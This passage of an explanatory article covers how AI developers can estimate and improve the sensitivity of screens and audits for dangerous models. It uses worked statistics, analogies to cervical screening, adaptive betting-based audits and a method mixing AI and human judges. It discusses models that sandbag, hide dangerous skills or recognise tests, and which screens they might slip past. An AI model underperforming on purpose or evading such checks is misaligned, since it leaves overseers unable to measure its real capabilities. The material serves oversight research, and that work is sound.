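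If an audit misses half of all dangerous AI models, whether or not the screen flagged them, the developer will underestimate how many there are. The estimate of the screen's sensitivity will still be about right on average, because the audit halves both the number of dangerous models found among those flagged and the total number found. The estimate will be too high if the audit does worse on models that passed the screen, as it might if some models recognise both tests. An auditor's false alarms can also distort the estimate. In the example of the 100 models, wrongly calling one passed model dangerous would add seven to the estimated number of misses.

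Britain took another approach to smears. Experts recommended a 60-second recheck of every negative slide over a full-speed recheck of 10% of them, because it was as sensitive in preventing misses (Castanon 2020, *Technological advances*). The AI equivalent would be a second cheap test of every model that passed the first, preferably one that works differently. This might catch more dangerous models than a few random audits would, but it wouldn't show how many both tests had missed.

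### Planting known faults

At least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal slides in with the negative ones to see whether the second look would catch them. AI developers can similarly train a model to have and hide a dangerous skill, or to underperform on purpose, and see whether the screen flags it. Researchers have already trained such models to test auditors, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

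Planting faults is the only measure here that produces dangerous models on demand. A developer who plants faults in 20 models and finds that the screen flags 18 can estimate its sensitivity to such faults at 68% to 99%. Waiting for 20 naturally dangerous models could take many years. Planted faults can also test the auditors, provided the auditors don't know which models have them.

Planting faults can show that a screen uses too few tokens, or that a model can evade it by deliberately underperforming, but the result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones. A random audit gives experts a chance to find a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

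### Rules for ordering an audit

The simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the score at which a model gets an audit. This catches models that fall just short of the original score, but it is a poor way to catch models that the benchmark badly underestimates. Suppose a developer audits every model that scores at least 80% on a benchmark. Of ten dangerous models, five score above 80%, three score between 65% and 80%, and two score below 40% because they ran out of tokens. Lowering the threshold to 65% raises the screen's sensitivity from 50% to 80%. To catch the last two, the developer would have to lower it below 40%, and might then be auditing nearly every model.

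Adding a different kind of screen can be more useful if a flag from any one screen triggers an audit. The next table shows the earlier case of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, with screens that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Number of screens | Dangerous models flagged | Sound models flagged | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 19 | 23.5 |
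| 2 | 4.95 | 34.2 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 4.995 | 46.4 | 51.4 |

The second screen catches most of what the first missed, while the third adds almost nothing except false alarms. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* finds the same trade-off in people, where retesting those with negative results reduces missed disease but increases false positives. At the earlier prices, running the second screen on all 100 models costs as much as one audit and leads to 15.7 more audits, for a total extra cost of 16.7 audits. It sends 0.45 more dangerous models to audit, and audits catch only 90% of the dangerous models they examine, so the developer finds about 0.41 more (0.45 × 0.9). The second screen is therefore worth adding if missing a dangerous model costs more than about 41 audits (16.7 / 0.41).

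All this depends on the screens being different. Two benchmarks that both stop a model after a million tokens tend to miss the same long attacks. A multiple-choice test and a long hacking exercise have less in common, and a check of how much computing power the developer used doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. When several screens can trigger an audit, the correction for verification bias must account for their combined results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes' method to three screens.

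Developers can also audit on fixed dates regardless of screening results, much as under Anthropic's old six-month trigger. This can catch faults that none of the screens look for, as well as gradual changes, such as an old model becoming more useful to attackers. The results are also less biased than those from flagged models alone, because the date determines which models are audited. But a dangerous model released the day after an audit could be in use for six months before the next one, and if people can download its weights, the developer won't be able to withdraw it after the audit.

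*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining three kinds of check: periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture; reviews after major events, such as a release or a serious incident; and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly. It also says that auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if auditors clear a model assuming it has no internet access, their conclusion would lapse when the developer connects it.

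An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason for an audit, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. To apply this consistently, a developer could predict each score from the model's results in other subjects. If a model does as well as expected in chemistry and mathematics but 20 points worse than predicted in virology, testers could check whether it refused to answer, give it more time, or train it briefly on similar tasks. This could catch broken tests, poor prompting and selective underperformance. It won't catch a model that lowers its scores evenly across all subjects, or a test weakness that also affected every earlier model, because the prediction would also be too low by a similar amount.

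These rules are easier to trust if the developer writes them down before it sees any scores. Otherwise a team with a release date may find reasons not to audit a model that scores just above the threshold. The Forum reports that some developers register their methods and scoring criteria in advance, but that this can be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. A reasonable compromise might be to let testers add audits after seeing the results, but not cancel them.

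### Betting against a model

Auditors rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few things, concentrate on whatever looks weak, and stop when they are convinced or run out of time. Ordinary statistics don't allow for this. A tester who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every question and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually "find" a fault in a sound model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a method whose error limits hold however the auditor chooses the questions and whenever they stop. The method tests the hypothesis that the model has no serious weakness, meaning no sizeable group of questions on which its average score falls below a chosen level. The opposing hypothesis is that the auditor has a strategy that will find such a group within a set number of questions.

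The auditor tests the claim that the model is sound by making a series of imaginary bets. Suppose the model must be 80% accurate, and the auditor bets that it is only 60% accurate in some groups.

1. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and picks a group of questions that looks weak.
2. The model answers a question drawn at random from that group, and someone grades the answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the money doubles (0.4 / 0.2). If it is right, the auditor keeps three-quarters (0.6 / 0.8).
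4. The auditor chooses the next group, using everything learned so far, and bets all the money again.
5. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the auditor concludes that the model has a serious weakness.

If the model's accuracy in a group is exactly 80%, the average result of a bet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so on average the auditor breaks even, or loses if accuracy is higher. No way of choosing groups can therefore make money on average against a sound model, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, which gives the 5% error limit. But if accuracy in the chosen group is only 50%, the money typically grows by about 22% per question and reaches 20 units after about 15 questions.

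To pass the model, the auditor starts betting the other way at question m. If they bet that accuracy is 90%, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.125 and each wrong one halves it, so they need at least 26 right answers to reach 20 units. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor must wait until question m, because before then no valid test can do better than chance at showing that the auditor's search has failed.

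They also developed versions that adjust the size of the bet as the auditor learns and allow for a slow start by spreading the money over many possible starting points. The version that did both was best at finding faults.

A pass means only that this auditor, with this strategy, didn't keep finding weak groups. It is evidence that the whole model is sound if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that existed and m is large enough. In the experiments, auditors with inflexible plans often passed models with a serious fault.

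Zhou and colleagues tried the method on science questions, with simulated faults in chemistry, and on a real system that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. In the simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only about 15 to 25 questions. They did not try it on dangerous capabilities, where it would be harder to use. In the experiments, a weak group had to make up at least 5% of all questions, while a dangerous prompt might be one in 100,000. A model that underperforms on purpose would also distort the bets, which rely on its answers showing what it can do. The method is probably better for finding where a model's safeguards are unreliable than for showing that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

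### Deciding which AI judgments a human should check

The method that Ham and colleagues developed for combining AI judges with human ones, called SCALE, answers a narrower question: whether the share of bad responses is at one level or at a higher one. Suppose that a developer can accept 2% but not 5%. SCALE then works as follows:

1. The developer sets limits on both kinds of error and collects enough responses in advance to settle the question even if humans have to grade them all.
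2. It starts an evidence score at zero. Evidence for 5% raises the score, and evidence for 2% lowers it.
3. For each response, SCALE chooses between a human and an AI judge. After an AI judgment, it may also ask a human.
4. If the score rises above an upper limit, the developer concludes that the share is 5%. If it falls below a lower limit, the developer concludes that it is 2%.
5. If the responses run out first, the developer uses a conventional test, either all human or all AI, which it chose before seeing any data.

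A human verdict of "bad" adds ln(0.05 / 0.02), or 0.92, to the score. An AI verdict adds less because the AI judge makes mistakes. If the judge flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, it will flag 14% of all responses when 5% of them are bad, and 11.6% when 2% are. A flag therefore adds only ln(0.14 / 0.116), or 0.19. If a human then confirms that the response is bad, the score rises by the remaining 0.73.

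SCALE sends humans the AI judgments where a human check adds the most information. In this example, checking a flagged response provides more than 40 times as much information on average as checking one that the AI passed, so humans would mostly see flagged responses. This pattern can cause verification bias, but SCALE avoids it because its calculations include how often the AI judge passes a bad response.

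The basic version of SCALE assumes that the developer already knows this error rate. Another version estimates it from a pilot in which humans and the AI grade the same responses, and allows for the uncertainty in the estimate. The pilot has to include bad responses that the AI passed, or the developer will have little idea how often that happens. If 2% of responses are bad and the AI misses a tenth of those, a random pilot of 1,000 responses would contain only about two such misses. The estimate could easily depend on a handful of cases, which is the problem that Cronin and Vickers describe.

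SCALE also assumes that human verdicts are always right and that responses are independent of each other. The first assumption may be reasonable when people judge whether a reply breaks a written policy, but it is much less reasonable when they judge whether a reply would help someone make a pathogen. Ham and colleagues tested the method in numerical simulations, not on dangerous capabilities. Because SCALE estimates how common bad responses are, a developer could use it to check a content filter, but not to rule out a single catastrophic answer.
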